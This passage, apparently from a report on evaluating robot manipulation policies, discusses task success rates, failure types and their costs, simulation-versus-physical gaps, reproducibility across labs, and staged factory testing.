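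Gemini Robotics 2.5's success rate also varies by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking a hanging mug down to the table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. DeepMind reports that success rates across more than 200 tasks rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier model. A relative gain does not show how reliable the robot is, since a rise of 100% could be from 10% to 20% or from 48% to 96%.

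### The same score with different faults

Zhang and colleagues also sorted 180 failures by the earliest error that led to each. Missed grasps caused 32%, badly timed releases 18%, gradual drift off course 15%, and failures to follow the instruction 10%. They attributed the remaining 25% to faults inside the model, including perception misalignment (9%), which includes errors in judging depth, and gaps in connecting words to the scene (6%). They conclude that most failures come from small errors of position and timing, not from misunderstanding.

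These shares pool four policies, so they don't describe any one of them. ACT mostly drifted off course or made unsteady second grasps. π0 more often misplaced objects because it misjudged depth, and sometimes lost track of multi-step commands. More demonstrations with objects in varied positions might help ACT, but would do less for a policy that can already find the object and then misreads the second half of an instruction.

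The shares also depend on the tasks. Wiping a dish or unzipping a bag involves few possible targets, so the robot has little chance to pick the wrong one. In Spa-Bench tasks that identified an object by its place in a row, almost every failure on new pairings was a wrong-target error. A different sample of failures might also have given different shares. The study's stated design implies roughly 1,750 failures on the physical robot alone, and the 180 are about a tenth of that number.

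Two models can both score zero on a task but fail in different ways. In a simulated test with three coloured cubes, neither π0 nor OpenVLA-OFT, a faster-running variant of OpenVLA, ever stacked one cube on another. π0 often grasped the right cube and then dropped it or let it slide off, while OpenVLA-OFT could not pick up a cube. Judged by the stacking score alone, the two would seem equally far from success.

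Success rates on separate steps can be a poor guide to success on a long task. In the same test, π0 picked up the blue cube in about 75% of rollouts when that was the whole instruction, but in only about 35% when the instruction was to put the blue cube on top of the red one. The first movement was the same, so the longer instruction alone seems to have made the pickup less reliable.

### The cost of a failure

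For a user, the expected harm from failures is the sum, over each kind of failure, of its probability multiplied by the harm it causes. A success rate reflects only the total probability of failure, not how much harm each kind causes.

Two hypothetical robots each sort brackets with a 96% success rate over a shift of 428 attempts. The first drops 17 brackets, and a worker spends half a minute on each, or 8.5 minutes in total. The second drops 15 and puts 2 wrong brackets in the containers. If each wrong bracket holds up the line for ten minutes before anyone finds it, the second robot's errors take up 27.5 minutes. A dropped part is easy to notice, but a competent movement to the wrong part looks like success until later. The wrong-target errors that Spa-Bench and BEHAVIOR-Spatial count separately therefore matter to a user out of proportion to their share of the failures.

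A robot that stops when it is unsure may keep a wrong part off the production line. But the arms on Spa-Bench that stayed still also did so when they should have moved, so staying still is not by itself evidence of caution.

The human time a failure takes depends on whether the robot can recover. If a robot drops a bracket, picks it up and continues, it loses a few seconds. If it freezes, someone has to walk over and reset it, and a robot that needs this several times per shift may save no labour. This is presumably why Figure counted interventions separately from placement accuracy. Most benchmarks end the rollout at success or at the time limit and then reset the scene, so they do not measure whether the robot could have carried on.

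Long runs also bring changes that a short test misses, such as shifts in lighting, slight camera movement, and worn parts. In Spartanburg, the most common hardware failure was in the robot's forearm, which packs three moving joints and their electronics into a small space. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model and built calibration tools to make its robots behave alike. A policy that starts a shift at 99% and ends it at 93% could average 96%, and the average alone would not show the decline.

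### From simulation to a physical arm

Few laboratories can run thousands of rollouts on a physical robot, so much of the evidence comes from simulators. The benchmarks in earlier sections that used both simulators and physical robots differ in how well the simulator scores predict the physical ones.

| Test | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| ToyBlocks, single actions | 80% | 81% |
| ToyBlocks, spelling a word | 55.5% | 50% (15 of 30) |
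| RoboFollow, π0.5 on training instructions | 100% | 50% (20 of 40) |
| RoboFollow, π0.5 on new instructions | 32% | 15% (6 of 40) |

The simulated and real ToyBlocks scores match closely, but in RoboFollow's attributes family, π0.5 did about half as well on the real arm as in simulation in both conditions. That comparison is rough because the simulated figures are Intent scores, which include partial credit. Still, new instructions hurt π0.5 badly both in simulation and on the real arm, so the simulator correctly showed the effect it was built to test. A simulator can therefore show which condition is harder without accurately predicting how often a robot will fail.

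Success in one simulator may not even predict success in another. OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1% on LIBERO. Zhang and colleagues took a version trained for LIBERO and, without further training, asked it to pick up a red, green or blue cube in their own simulated scene. It failed in every rollout. Under the same conditions, π0 succeeded in 60% to 80% of rollouts with the cubes in their usual positions. Zhang and colleagues found that failures in the simulator came mostly from inexact contact and poor timing, while those on the real robot also involved soft materials, changing light and errors in measured depth.

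### Testing the same policy twice

Two laboratories that test the same policy will rarely get the same score. If the true success rate is 80% and each laboratory runs 20 rollouts, their scores will differ by about 10 percentage points on average through chance alone. Cowling's repeated runs of ten placements differed by two successes on average. Chance can also account for this, since two such runs of a policy that succeeds half the time would differ by about 1.8 successes on average.

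Some disagreements between studies are too large to be due to chance. Grachev and colleagues measured π0's average success rate across LIBERO's four suites at 71.9%. Li's scores for π0 on three of those suites average about 97%, so the four-suite average would be 72.5% even if the model scored zero on the fourth. The two studies must have used different versions of the model or different test settings, although both call it π0.

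That disagreement arose in simulation, where a tester can restore the starting scene exactly. On a physical robot, the tester also has to reproduce the camera positions, the lighting and the table. Zhang and colleagues used the same starting positions for all four policies and alternated between them, so that a change in the room would affect them all. This makes comparisons within one laboratory fairer, but it doesn't reduce the differences between laboratories.

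Their report lists 50 trials for each policy, task and setting. A success rate from 50 trials is always an even percentage, yet many of their results are odd, such as 87%. Those figures must come from a different number of trials or from further calculation, so a reader cannot reliably work out the confidence intervals.

### What simple benchmarks are good for

A simple simulated benchmark is more precise and easier to repeat than these physical tests. The standard LIBERO protocol has 2,000 rollouts, which narrows the uncertainty on a score of 97.5% to less than one percentage point either way. Anyone with the software can repeat it without buying a robot arm. The score measures something narrow, but it is useful for noticing that a change to a model has broken something.

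A small test is better at showing that a policy lacks an ability than that it is reliable. If a policy fails all 20 of its rollouts, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 16%, which rules out any useful level of skill. If it succeeds in all 20, the interval starts at 84%, so the true rate could still be far below what a factory needs. Spa-Bench's three policies never succeeded in 150 attempts to add or remove an object in a new pairing, so their combined success rate is very unlikely to be above 2.5%, and no larger test is needed to decide against using them for that task.

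Companies can therefore use cheap tests to reject robots early and run expensive tests only on the robots that pass. BMW Group, for example, assesses a robot on paper, tests it in the robot manufacturer's laboratory on tasks from BMW's production, tries it briefly in a plant, and only then begins a pilot.

In Spartanburg, BMW Group found that the move from the laboratory to the production line went faster than expected, because movements trained in the laboratory soon ran stably in full shifts. A welding fixture stays in one place and takes the same parts every time, so a memorised movement is less of a weakness there than in a kitchen. A benchmark with fixed layouts may be a fair first test for such a station, as long as the fixture stays in the same position.
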